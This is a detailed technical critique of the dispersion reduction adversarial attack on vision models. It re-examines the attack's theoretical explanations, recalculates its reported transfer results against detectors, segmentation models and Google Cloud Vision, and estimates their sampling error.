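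Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so lowering every box's confidence by the same amount would change the score only if some boxes fell below the confidence cutoff. The cutoff therefore affects how much of the damage comes from boxes vanishing, and Lu and colleagues do not state the cutoffs they used.

### The "featureless image" hypothesis

Jia and colleagues gave a more intuitive explanation in the first version of the paper and kept it in later versions. They suggest that minimizing dispersion makes an image "featureless", because later layers can detect few features once the attack has suppressed the activations. Lu and colleagues go further in their introduction, saying that the following layers cannot obtain any useful information, whatever the task.

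A perfectly flat feature map carries only one number, its mean, but a partly flattened map can keep all the original information. For example, halving each activation's distance from the mean turns $(4, 0, 1, 3)$ into $(3, 1, 1.5, 2.5)$. The order and relative spacing stay the same, and doubling the distances recovers the original exactly. However, the later layers have fixed weights and biases that were not trained to use the information at this smaller scale.

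One of the paper's examples also suggests that some information survives the attack. Google's labelling service labelled a photograph "barn owl" before the attack and "vertebrate" afterwards, both with 99% confidence. The more general label is still correct, as though the details of the bird had been lost but not its overall form. A single chosen image cannot show that this is typical, but the result does not look like the output for an image with no features.

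Flattening also raises activations below the mean, so "suppressed" describes only half of what it does. In the example, lowering only the strong activations to the mean gives $(2, 0, 1, 2)$, with logits of 4 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2 for "car". Every score falls, but "dog" still wins. Raising only the weak activations to the mean gives $(4, 2, 2, 3)$, and "cat" then beats "dog" by 7 to 5. Suppression therefore fits vanishing objects better than it fits wrong labels, which are more consistent with raising weak activations.

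If the attack measures dispersion after a ReLU, it probably works mainly by suppressing strong activations. Real feature maps often contain many zeros after a ReLU. Suppose that 90 of 100 activations are 0 and the other 10 are 10. The mean is 1, so each strong activation is nine units from the mean and each zero is one unit away. The gradient of the dispersion is therefore nine times as large at each strong activation as at each zero, and the ReLU then blocks the gradient at the zeros.

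### Which activations matter

In the partial-map tests on VGG-16, flattening a box around the most active area worked almost as well as flattening the whole map. Flattening only the highest 20% of values worked poorly, even though this account makes strong activations look like the obvious target. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with FCN, whose mIoU was 14.2 with the whole map flattened, 14.9 with the box and 38.5 with only the highest values.

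In the four-number example, averaging the two highest values leaves the "dog" logit at exactly 7, but this doesn't mean the strongest activations are unimportant. Flattening only the highest values leaves them far above the rest, so the later layers still receive a clear signal that something is present at those positions.

The box variant flattens strong and weak activations together, so it can remove the contrast between them. The two results most likely mean that later layers depend mainly on the difference between strong and weak activations in the busiest part of the map, and much less on differences among the strongest activations.

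The results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate fit this reading less well. The two partial variants were only 2.3 mAP apart on YOLOv3. On the segmentation models, flattening only the highest values did slightly more damage than the box variant. FCN scored 19.6 mIoU with only the highest values flattened, compared with 20.9 for the box variant and 18.7 when the attack flattened the whole map.

Differences in the number of zeros could explain this. If only 10% of a map's activations are above zero, the highest 20% includes as many zeros as strong activations, and flattening that group pulls the strong values down by half. But if half of the map is above zero, the group contains only strong values, and flattening leaves them high. The Inception-v3 layer may have had more zeros than the VGG-16 layer, but this is a guess because the supplement does not report the number for either layer.

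A more informative comparison would lower the highest 20% of activations to the mean of the whole map. This would show whether suppressing strong activations is enough by itself, which neither partial variant can show.

*NAT* (2025) examines other middle-layer attacks, in which a trained generator network produces the perturbation, and reports that they mostly disrupt a small set of neurons representing a single concept. Those attacks use a different loss, so the finding does not carry over directly to DR, but it shows that a loss defined over a whole layer can mainly affect a few of its neurons. Measuring the average change in each channel would reveal whether DR does the same.

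### Raising the dispersion instead

If flattening weakens the correct class, as the covariance argument implies, then the opposite attack, which increases the spread, should strengthen it. Doubling the spread in the example gives $(6, -2, 0, 4)$, which raises the "dog" logit from 7 to 12 and leaves the highest other logit at 4.

Haleta and colleagues compared this attack with its opposite in *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*. Raising the standard deviation of a middle layer also made detectors and segmentation models perform worse, and in most of their tests it did more damage than lowering it. The difference ranged from small to substantial and was clearest for DeepLab. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 16.

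They suggest that it is easier to push activations apart than to bring them together. In a layer of MobileNetV2, they found channels whose activations were negatively correlated, so that one tended to be high where the other was low. Flattening has to bring such channels to the same value, while amplification only has to exaggerate an existing difference. With the same limit on pixel changes, amplification may therefore distort the layer more than flattening does. On their account, the later layers fail because the distorted activations are unlike any those layers received in training.

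This result is a serious problem for the covariance argument as a full explanation of DR. The argument could still be right about flattening if amplification does damage in another way, for example by strongly activating filters unrelated to the object. A simpler possibility is that any large disturbance to a middle layer disrupts later layers, and reducing dispersion is one convenient way to create such a disturbance. Comparing DR with random changes of the same size to the same feature map would help distinguish these explanations.

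### From the surrogate to the target

The derivation describes a single network, but the target receives only the altered image, not the surrogate's feature map, and computes its own features from it. The covariance argument therefore explains transfer only if the image also flattens the target's features.

Lu and colleagues fill this gap with the hypothesis that networks share early features. To support the claim that flattening one layer weakens later ones, they present a figure in which an image that flattens conv3.3 of VGG-16 also distorts conv5.3. Their layer-by-layer chart of standard deviations is also for VGG-16, so neither the figure nor the chart shows what happens inside a detector.

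Researchers could fairly easily make the missing measurement on the public targets, because they can read these models' internal activations even though the assumed attacker cannot. If DR images lowered the standard deviation of activations in the middle of Faster R-CNN's backbone, and lowered it most on the images where detection failed, the flattening explanation would be much stronger. If detection failed without such a drop, the cause would have to be some other change the perturbation makes to the target's features.

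## Reported transfer to object detection and semantic segmentation

Lu and colleagues tested perturbations from all three surrogates on five public detectors and two segmentation models. They measured the target models' outputs on thousands of altered photographs, but not what happens inside the models. The paper also lists DeepLabv3+ as a target, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives results for it.

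Lu and colleagues used 1,000 images each from the COCO and PASCAL VOC validation sets and 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set. They scored the COCO and VOC results against human annotations and used relative scores for ImageNet. All seven target models were trained on COCO, so the VOC scores counted only the 20 categories that the two datasets share. The perturbation budget was 16 throughout.

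Each baseline attack ran twice. The short run used the baseline's usual settings, 20 steps of size 1 (1.6 for TI-DIM). The long run used DR's settings, 100 steps of size 4. The main tables include DR results only for the long run's settings.

### Scores on COCO

The table below gives the COCO results for the long runs. Each pair shows the target's score under DR, then its score under whichever baseline lowered it most.

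| Target | Published clean score | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | – | 19.8 / 19.0 | 24.2 / 27.1 | 22.7 / 22.3 |
| RetinaNet (mAP) | 35.0 | 5.3 / 5.8 | 8.5 / 10.4 | 6.8 / 8.8 |
| SSD (mAP) | – | 3.9 / 6.5 | 9.0 / 10.4 | 4.7 / 7.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 37.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 8.3 / 9.9 | 2.3 / 5.0 |
| Mask R-CNN (mAP) | 37.9 | 3.2 / 4.6 | 9.8 / 11.1 | 3.0 / 5.7 |
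| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 67.4 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 23.2 / 29.0 | 22.7 / 25.9 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 63.7 | 12.9 / 16.2 | 17.1 / 21.3 | 16.4 / 19.0 |

Lu and colleagues do not report the targets' scores on the same COCO and VOC images before the attack. Four of the clean scores in the table come from *torchvision.models*, PyTorch's documentation for the library that supplied those models. The RetinaNet score comes from the README of the implementation that Lu and colleagues cite, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

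DR with VGG-16 as the surrogate reduced Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 2.5 and FCN from 63.7 to 12.9, but these drops are only approximate, partly because the clean and attacked detector scores may be defined differently. The published clean scores average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, whereas the DR tables list no threshold. YOLOv3 scored 46.8 on COCO under one of the weaker baseline runs, well above the clean scores of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which suggests that Lu and colleagues used a looser threshold such as 0.5. In that case, the detectors' true clean scores would be higher than those in the table, and the drops larger.

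Image size probably has the opposite effect. The paper reports altered images of 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 299 by 299 for Inception-v3. A typical COCO photograph is about 640 pixels wide, so an object 32 pixels wide would shrink to about 11 at the smaller size. The torchvision detectors enlarge small images before processing them, but this cannot restore lost detail. If Lu and colleagues gave the detectors these small images, some of the drop from 37.0 would come from the shrinking alone.

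The ImageNet scores compare each target model's output on the altered image with its own output on the clean image, so they largely avoid both problems, provided the two copies were the same size. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Lu and colleagues report relative scores of 1.2 for Faster R-CNN, 1.5 for Mask R-CNN, 3.6 for RetinaNet, 4.1 for SSD and 17.0 for YOLOv3. The first four detectors kept almost none of their original output.

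The segmentation models kept more of their performance, with relative scores of 16.5 for DeepLabv3 and 12.4 for FCN. Neither score means the model failed completely. A model that marked every pixel as background would have an mIoU of about 3.3 if background made up 70% of the reference pixels, since its IoU would be 0.70 for background and 0 for the other 20 categories.

However, the baselines also did a lot of damage. On ImageNet, even the short run of PGD on VGG-16 reduced Faster R-CNN's relative score to 6.4. Strong transfer from this classifier to this detector therefore does not require a dispersion loss or any of the refinements in the other three baselines. Some of the damage may not require an optimized perturbation, because random noise of the same strength also degrades an image, but none of the tables includes such noise as a control.

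### How often DR did best

Lu and colleagues count 25 wins for dispersion reduction (DR) in 30 detection cases on COCO and VOC, and 11 in 12 segmentation cases. The detection count is right, but the segmentation count should be 10, because another attack lowered DeepLabv3's score further in two cases. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DeepLabv3 scored 21.8 on VOC under DR and 21.6 under MI-FGSM. With ResNet-152, it scored 27.0 under DR and 26.6 under TI-DIM. On ImageNet, DR did best in 17 of 21 cases, as the paper states.

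In object detection on COCO and VOC, DR lost five of six cases on YOLOv3 but won all 24 on the other four detectors. On ImageNet, it lost two of three cases on YOLOv3 and won all 12 on the other detectors. In semantic segmentation across the three datasets, DR won all nine cases on FCN but only five of nine on DeepLabv3.

YOLOv3 also kept more of its performance than any other detector. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DR reduced it to 19.8 mAP on COCO and 38.2 on VOC, compared with 2.5 and 2.8 for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3's different backbone is not enough to explain this, because SSD's backbone also differs from those of the other detectors, and DR did very well on SSD.

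VGG-16 was the most effective surrogate and the least accurate classifier. PyTorch lists top-1 error rates on ImageNet of 28.4% for VGG-16, 22.6% for Inception-v3 and 21.7% for ResNet-152. The detectors' average score under DR on COCO and VOC was 9.8 with VGG-16, 11.1 with ResNet-152 and 17.5 with Inception-v3. The surrogates ranked in the same order under TI-DIM, so the ranking is not specific to the dispersion loss. The comparison may understate Inception-v3's effectiveness, because its images contain 78% more pixels and give the detectors more detail.

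### Recalculating the average lead

Lu and colleagues report that DR lowered the average detection score across COCO and VOC to 12.8 mAP, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the strongest baseline. For segmentation, they report that DR lowered the average to 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9 for DIM.

These comparisons favour DR because each baseline average pools the short and long runs, while the DR average contains only long runs. The 30 detection scores for TI-DIM add up to 561.4 for the short run and 441.3 for the long one:

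$$\frac{561.4}{30} = 18.7, \qquad \frac{441.3}{30} = 14.7, \qquad \frac{561.4 + 441.3}{60} = 16.7$$

The 30 DR scores add up to 382.9, for a mean of 12.8. With the same step size and number of steps, DR therefore leads TI-DIM by 1.9 points, about half the published margin. The November 2019 preprint by Lu and colleagues contains the same detection scores and pooled average as the CVPR version, so the discrepancy predates that version.

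The same calculation for every attack gives the following averages on COCO and VOC.

| Attack | Detection, short run | Detection, long run | Detection, as published | Segmentation, short run | Segmentation, long run | Segmentation, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 39.9 | 27.2 | 33.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 28.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
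| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| DR | – | 12.8 | 12.8 | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Every published baseline average is the mean of the short and long runs, which inflates DR's lead. For segmentation, DIM is still the strongest baseline when only the long runs are counted, but DR's lead over it falls from 5.9 points to 3.3. The ImageNet averages have the same problem, and counting only the long runs reduces DR's lead from 3.8 points to 2.1 for detection and from 4.8 to 2.3 for segmentation.

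One detection score for DIM looks like an error. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Mask R-CNN scored 27.7 on VOC after the short run and 44.6 after the long one. In every other detection case, the long run did more damage. If the true value were 24.6, DIM's long-run average would be 15.9 instead of 16.6. TI-DIM would still be the strongest baseline, so the 1.9-point lead over it would not change.

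That lead also combines two different results. On YOLOv3, DR averaged 32.3 and TI-DIM 30.2, so TI-DIM did better by about 2 points. On the other four detectors, DR averaged 7.9 and TI-DIM 10.8, so DR did better by about 3 points, or 27%. Lu and colleagues give no error margins, and some of DR's wins are tiny, such as 14.3 against 14.6 for Faster R-CNN on VOC. But DR won all 24 comparisons on these four detectors, which is unlikely to be due to the choice of images, even though the cases overlap.

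PGD is probably the best comparison for isolating the effect of the dispersion loss. If DR takes sign-based steps, as seems likely, the two attacks differ mainly in the loss and in PGD's random start. In the long runs, replacing PGD's classification loss with the dispersion loss lowered the average detection score from 20.7 to 12.8 and the average segmentation score from 27.2 to 20.0, a large improvement. DIM and TI-DIM get their better results partly from momentum and random resizing, which DR does not use in these tests. Adding them to DR might strengthen it, but Lu and colleagues do not try this.

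The ImageNet results also help test the argument that classification attacks transfer poorly across tasks because they need a label. Every ImageNet photograph has a suitable label, but many in COCO and VOC do not, and Lu and colleagues do not say which labels the baselines used there. If missing labels were the baselines' main handicap, DR's lead should be much smaller on ImageNet. In the long runs, DR led in detection by 2.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 on COCO and VOC. In segmentation, it led by 2.3 points on ImageNet and 3.3 on COCO and VOC. The two sets of scores use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of DR's advantage comes from something other than avoiding labels, probably from acting directly on a middle layer.

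### The claims of 52% and 31%

In the introduction to their CVPR paper, Lu and colleagues report that DR gives 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best baseline. In the abstract, they describe the difference only as "a large margin".

The averages do not support either percentage. On COCO and VOC, 12.8 is about 23% lower than 16.7, and 20.0 is also about 23% lower than 25.9. On ImageNet, the published averages give reductions of 34% for detection and 22% for segmentation. Comparing only the long runs makes all of these smaller:

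| Images and task | Reduction from published averages | Reduction with equal settings |
|---|---|---|
| COCO and VOC, detection | 23% | 13% |
| COCO and VOC, segmentation | 23% | 14% |
| ImageNet, detection | 34% | 22% |
| ImageNet, segmentation | 22% | 12% |

Dividing the gap by DR's score instead of the baseline's gives larger percentages but doesn't reproduce the claims either. For detection, it gives 31% on COCO and VOC and 51% on ImageNet. These are close to the two published numbers, but the published 31% is for segmentation, where this calculation gives 29% and 28%.

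The claim may also be based on comparing DR's long run with the baselines' short runs. In segmentation, DR's 20.0 is 31% lower than TI-DIM's short-run average of 28.9, although DIM was slightly stronger at 28.6. The corresponding reduction for detection is only 32%, so this comparison cannot explain the 52%.

Some detection cases do show a reduction as large as claimed. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SSD scored 7.6 on VOC under DR and 16.1 under the strongest baseline, a reduction of 53%. In segmentation, however, the largest reduction in any one case is about 20%. The 52% may describe a favourable case or a calculation that the paper does not explain, and neither percentage should be quoted as DR's typical advantage.

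### Short and long runs

Lu and colleagues also tested how the number of steps affects transfer. They ran all the attacks for 20, 100 and 500 steps on COCO images and measured the effect on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and two versions of SSD. One of the SSD versions uses a ResNet-50 backbone and appears in no other test.

Lu and colleagues found no sign that more steps harmed transfer for any attack, in contrast to the overfitting seen between classifiers. The usual settings of 20 small steps therefore understate what the baselines can do against detectors, and pooling those runs with longer ones affects the results. They were right to rerun the baselines with 100 steps, but their headline averages do not make full use of those longer runs.

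The paper also concludes that dispersion reduction (DR) after 20 steps beats every baseline after 500. Its chart omits YOLOv3, the detector on which the baselines do best, and the paper does not state the step size for this test. The claim fails in at least one case when DR uses a step size of 1. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, RetinaNet scored 5.92 on COCO after 20 steps of DR, but 5.8 after 100 steps of MI-FGSM with a step size of 4.

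The supplement allows a fairer comparison of short runs. Its tests on parts of the feature map include ordinary DR as a reference, run on COCO with 20 steps of size 1. These settings match the baselines' short runs, except that TI-DIM takes slightly larger steps. DR did more damage than every baseline in all 18 combinations of surrogate and target, including the three on YOLOv3.

The table shows how DR's lead over the strongest baseline for each task changes with the length of the run. Results are averaged over the four detectors and two segmentation models targeted in that test.

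| COCO average | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, DR | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| Detection, TI-DIM | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| Segmentation, DR | 20.8 | 18.3 |
| Segmentation, DIM | 26.7 | 22.3 |

In detection, DR leads by 3.7 points after the short run and 1.7 after the long one. TI-DIM gains 3.2 points from the extra steps, compared with 1.2 for DR. In segmentation, DR's lead falls from 5.9 points to 4.1. DR therefore seems to have most of its effect early, while the baselines partly catch up with more steps.

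On YOLOv3, the competing attacks catch up with DR when run for more steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the longer run lowered the detector's score under TI-DIM from 25.8 to 19.5, just below the 19.8 under DR. An attacker who can run only a few steps per image therefore has a clearer reason to prefer DR than one who can run hundreds.

One possible reason is that DR's gradients change direction less often. With 20 steps of size 1, a pixel value can use its full 16-unit budget only if at least 18 of the steps go the same way. An attack whose gradient signs keep changing would leave much of the budget unused and would gain more from larger or additional steps. Measuring how much of the budget each attack uses after 20 steps would test this explanation, but the papers do not report this measurement.

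Changes in the implementation may matter more than the number of steps. In the May 2019 layer test by Jia and colleagues, who used Adam, attacking the middle layer of VGG-16 reduced YOLOv3 to 33.8 mAP and RetinaNet to 18.3. The later ImageNet tests gave 17.0 and 3.6 with the same surrogate, layer and budget. The scores may not be fully comparable, because the two versions used different samples and Jia and colleagues do not say which boxes they treated as correct. Still, the differences of about 15 points are much larger than DR's lead over TI-DIM. A replication could easily find DR stronger or weaker than the baselines, depending on how carefully each attack is tuned.

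### Halving the perturbation budget

Lu and colleagues repeated the COCO test on YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 with a perturbation budget of 8. All attacks used 20 steps of size 1. Each pair of numbers lists the score under DR first, then the lowest score under any baseline.

| Surrogate | YOLOv3 (mAP) | DeepLabv3 (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.5 / 34.7 | 34.4 / 38.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 41.1 / 40.1 | 42.1 / 46.9 |
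| ResNet-152 | 33.6 / 37.3 | 36.5 / 42.5 |

DR did best in five of the six cases. In the sixth, PGD on Inception-v3 lowered YOLOv3's score to 40.1, while DR lowered it to 41.1. The supplement describes DR as better than the baselines without mentioning this exception.

The exception may be a mistake in the table. With a budget of 16 and otherwise the same settings, PGD left YOLOv3 at 46.8 when the surrogate was Inception-v3 and 39.4 when it was ResNet-152. The table for a budget of 8 gives 40.1 and 47.5. It is implausible that halving the budget made the Inception-v3 attack almost 7 points stronger. If someone swapped the two numbers, the correct scores at a budget of 8 would be 47.5 and 40.1, and both attacks would be slightly weaker than at 16. DR would then win all six cases.

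DR was considerably weaker at the smaller budget. With the same 20 steps, YOLOv3's average score over the three surrogates rose from 23.4 mAP at a budget of 16 to 35.4 at 8, and DeepLabv3's rose from 24.4 mIoU to 37.7. DR's lead over the strongest baseline in the short runs also fell on YOLOv3, from 5.2 points to 3.6. Lu and colleagues tested only these two targets at the smaller budget, so it is unclear whether Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN would still fail almost completely when the changes are harder to see.

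### Combining the surrogates

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several surrogates together, hoping that a pattern that works on all of them will transfer better. Lu and colleagues tried this on COCO with their three surrogates. The table compares the combined attack with the best single-surrogate result.

| Target | Best single surrogate | All three |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 19.82 | 19.24 |
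| RetinaNet (mAP) | 5.29 | 5.36 |
| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 2.25 | 2.53 |
| Mask R-CNN (mAP) | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 17.16 | 17.06 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 12.92 | 12.69 |

The combined attack did best on three targets and slightly worse on the other three. Its largest gain was 0.58 points, on YOLOv3. Lu and colleagues do not recommend it, because the small improvement does not justify the extra computation.

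The combined scores are all within 0.6 points of those for VGG-16 alone, so VGG-16 may have dominated the combination. The supplement does not explain how the attack combined the surrogates, but if it added the three standard deviations and the VGG-16 layer had the largest, reducing that one would have lowered the total most. Dividing each standard deviation by its value on the clean image would give the three networks more equal influence and might show whether DR can benefit from several surrogates.

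## Reported transfer to text recognition and Google Cloud Vision

Most of the public models that Lu and colleagues attacked have ResNet backbones, as does one of the surrogates. Google does not disclose the architecture or training data of its Cloud Vision services, so attacking them is closer to the situation DR assumes. Jia and colleagues sent altered photographs to four of these services for the first version of the paper.

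### The four services and their scores

| Service | Output | Test images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Categories for the whole image | ImageNet | Share of images that keep the same top label |
| Objects | Boxes with categories | ImageNet | mAP, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 |
| SafeSearch | Likelihood of adult or violent content | Pornographic images from the NSFW Data Scraper | Share of images still rated "likely" or "very likely" adult |
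| Texts | Boxes round text, with a transcript | COCO-Text | Average precision (AP) of the boxes, and share of words read correctly |

Jia and colleagues drew 100 images at random from each dataset because query fees ruled out a larger test, according to later versions of the paper. All scores are relative to Google's output on the clean images, so the clean score is 100. The published table also has a "baseline" row with the best published results of other systems, such as 82.5% for labels and 76.1% for words. The attack's damage should be measured from 100, not from these lower numbers.

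| Score | Surrogate | DR | DIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | VGG-16 | 23% | 39% | 41% |
| Labels | ResNet-152 | 25% | 49% | 37% |
| Objects (mAP) | VGG-16 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Objects (mAP) | ResNet-152 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| SafeSearch | VGG-16 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| SafeSearch | ResNet-152 | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Text boxes (AP) | VGG-16 | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 |
| Text boxes (AP) | ResNet-152 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
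| Words read | VGG-16 | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Words read | ResNet-152 | 9.5% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

DR did the most damage in nine of the ten comparisons. DIM did marginally better on text boxes with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Jia and colleagues put DR's average margin at 11%, which is close to the table's mean lead of 11.6 points over the stronger baseline in each comparison. The choice of surrogate made little difference to DR except on text, where VGG-16 worked better.

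The table counts some correct but less specific answers as failures, such as the photograph whose label changed from "barn owl" to "vertebrate" and one in which the object service replaced "turtle" with "animal". The label score may be especially sensitive to this, because if several labels for the same photograph have nearly equal confidence, a slight change could reorder them without removing any.

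The SafeSearch score also uses a cutoff, so an image counts as a failure even if its rating drops only one step on Google's scale, from "likely" to "possible". In Lu and colleagues' example, the rating fell further, from "likely" to "unlikely", but they do not report how many other images fell that far.

### Finding text and reading it

To recognize text, the service has to find each piece of text and then transcribe it, and the two text scores measure these tasks separately. Box precision falls if the service misses text, draws a box in the wrong place or marks text where there is none. The word score falls if the transcript is wrong, though differences in capitalization don't count.

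Errors in locating text and errors in reading it can occur separately. For example, the service may box a sign correctly but read "EXIT" as "EX1T". It may also draw one large box around two words that it previously boxed separately, yet still read both correctly.

One of the sample images in the CVPR paper shows the first kind of failure. Google read the clean photograph as "STOP", "HAWMER" and "TIME", and the altered one as "STO)", "HAWWER" and "TWC". It still found three pieces of text. If the boxes stayed in place, this image would score 100 for finding text and 0 for reading it. (The sign presumably says "HAMMER", but the relative score treats Google's original misreading as the right answer.)

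A word counts as wrong if any of its characters is wrong, so the word score can be very low even when many characters are read correctly. The three original readings contain 14 characters, and turning them into the new ones takes five single-character edits, so the character error rate is 36% while the word error rate is 100%. The 4.1% score for DR with VGG-16 as the surrogate means Google got very few whole words right, but the transcripts may still have contained many of the right letters.

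In the ResNet-152 results, DR and DIM were almost equal on text boxes, at 34.6 and 34.2, but Google read only 9.5% of words correctly under DR, compared with 15.1% under DIM. Jia and colleagues do not state whether a word counts as misread when the service fails to detect it. If so, the word score combines detection and recognition failures.

### Sampling error with 100 images

Lu and colleagues give no error margins for the Google results. For a simple percentage $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

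$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.23$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. With a different random sample, DR's label accuracy of 23% could plausibly have been anywhere from 15% to 31%, and DIM's 39% anywhere from 29% to 49%.

The same reasoning applies to DR's lead over the stronger baseline, shown in the next table. The table covers only labels and SafeSearch, where the result for each image is either right or wrong.

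| Service and surrogate | DR | Stronger baseline | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, VGG-16 | 23% | 39% (DIM) | 16 | 3 to 29 |
| Labels, ResNet-152 | 25% | 37% (MI-FGSM) | 12 | −1 to 25 |
| SafeSearch, VGG-16 | 35% | 57% (DIM) | 22 | 9 to 35 |
| SafeSearch, ResNet-152 | 31% | 60% (DIM) | 29 | 16 to 42 |

The SafeSearch lead is clear with both surrogates. The label lead is reasonably clear with VGG-16 and uncertain with ResNet-152. The attacks probably used the same images, but these intervals are calculated as if the samples were separate. If the attacks tended to succeed on the same images, the true intervals are narrower, but calculating them would require the results for each image.

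The object scores are harder to assess because mAP gives every category equal weight, however rare it is. If Google found 40 categories in the 100 clean images, each would contribute up to 2.5 points, and a single box could change the score by nearly that much if its category had only one example. DR's lead over DIM with VGG-16 is 3.6 points, so a couple of rare categories could account for it.

The margin of error for the word scores depends on how many words the images contained and how often words in the same image failed together. Even if the 100 images amounted to only 100 independent words, DR's 11.8-point lead over MI-FGSM with VGG-16 would have a margin of about 8 points. Its 5.6-point lead over DIM with ResNet-152 would have a margin of about 9 points with 100 independent words, but 4 with 500. It seems fairly safe to conclude that DR hurt word recognition more than MI-FGSM did when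 the surrogate was VGG-16, but less safe to conclude that it did more harm than DIM when the surrogate was ResNet-152.

### Weak baselines and missing controls

Besides sampling error, another reason for caution is that MI-FGSM and DIM ran for only 20 steps. In the same paper, longer runs made both attacks stronger against public models. On ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the longer run lowered DIM's relative detection score by an average of 4 points across the five public detectors. That is slightly more than DR's lead over DIM on Google's object service, but much less than its 22-point lead on SafeSearch, which short runs alone probably cannot explain.

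Later attacks of this kind use many more iterations. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) use 900 and report that the extra iterations help a lot when the attack also applies strong random transformations to the image. Their attacks are targeted, which makes them harder, so DIM might not need as many iterations here.

Lu and colleagues added stronger baselines to the tests on public models in their November 2019 preprint but reprinted the May table unchanged, so there are no Google results for TI-DIM, the strongest baseline against public detectors. DR also used a different optimiser from the other attacks in the table, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dispersion loss.

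Jia and colleagues also do not state which labels the baselines used for pornographic images and photographs of text. Such images often match no ImageNet class. If poor labels handicapped the baselines, DR's lead should be larger on these images than on ImageNet ones. It was larger on SafeSearch, but on text boxes DR led by 9 points with VGG-16 and trailed slightly with ResNet-152. The Google results therefore give only mixed support to the idea that DR benefits from avoiding labels.

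The Google tests, like those on public models, lack a random-noise control. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) found that unoptimised noise could make Google's service return completely different outputs. For ImageNet images, 14.25% impulse noise was enough on average. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, changing them by far more than 16 units, so the result cannot be used to predict the effect of weaker noise. It does show that some loss of accuracy may be unrelated to the surrogate.

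Image size could also matter, especially for text. The CVPR paper lists an image size of 224 pixels for both surrogates. If Jia and colleagues shrank a photograph from 640 pixels wide to 224 and kept its proportions, letters 20 pixels tall would become about 7 pixels tall, and the service might misread them even without an attack. They do not give the size of the clean images they sent to Google. If those were larger than the attacked images, the measured damage from the attack would include any errors caused by shrinking.

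Noise and shrinking would not easily explain why DR beat the other two attacks, because all three had the same budget and presumably the same image size. But both could make the absolute scores worse than the optimised perturbation alone would.

### Later attacks on commercial vision services

No known published study repeats the DR test on Google Cloud Vision or another commercial service. Later tests of other transfer attacks on such services suggest that an attack can be very effective without a dispersion loss.

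The closest comparison is *StyLess* (2023), which tested 1,000 ImageNet images and counted a success whenever Google's original top label changed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the MTDSI baseline, which combines momentum, random resizing and similar techniques, succeeded on 75.6% of the images, and the paper's own method succeeded on 85.2%. DR's label accuracies of 23% and 25% correspond to success rates of 77% and 75%, about the same as MTDSI. The comparison is loose because the surrogates and images differ and Google may have changed its model between the tests, but it gives little reason to think that DR has a lasting advantage on the label service.

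Attack success rates look much lower with a stricter definition of misclassification and a wider range of attacks. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested 180 combinations of attack and surrogate on four commercial platforms, with 200 starting images per task. DR was not among the attacks. For each ImageNet class, they listed the Google labels that would count as correct and recorded a misclassification only if none of these appeared with more than 50% confidence. A change from "barn owl" to "vertebrate" might not count as an error under this rule.

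On average, 23.2% of the altered images fooled Google, compared with 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba's Aliyun. These averages include several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and such attacks tend to transfer badly. Mao and colleagues found that single-step attacks generally transferred better than iterative ones. Their regression implies a misclassification rate on Google of about 31% for the single-step attack FGSM and 24% for PGD, given a surrogate with no pretraining and unaltered training data. They also found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best for attacking commercial services, which fits DR's similar results with VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on three of Google's four services.

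Random noise might well change a photograph's top label, but it is unlikely to make a chosen label such as "parachute" appear. Targeted attacks can therefore help rule out noise as the explanation. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that the chosen category appeared among Google's ten labels for 342 of 500 images, or 68%, compared with 232 for the baseline. DR cannot target a category, so this test cannot rule out noise as the explanation for its results.

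Even targeted tests need a control with clean images if they accept related labels. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), success rates on Google ranged from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog". The "bulldog" figure also counts the label "dog", which Google would return for many photographs of other breeds without any attack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still describes Google Cloud Vision as much harder to attack than the other models it studied.

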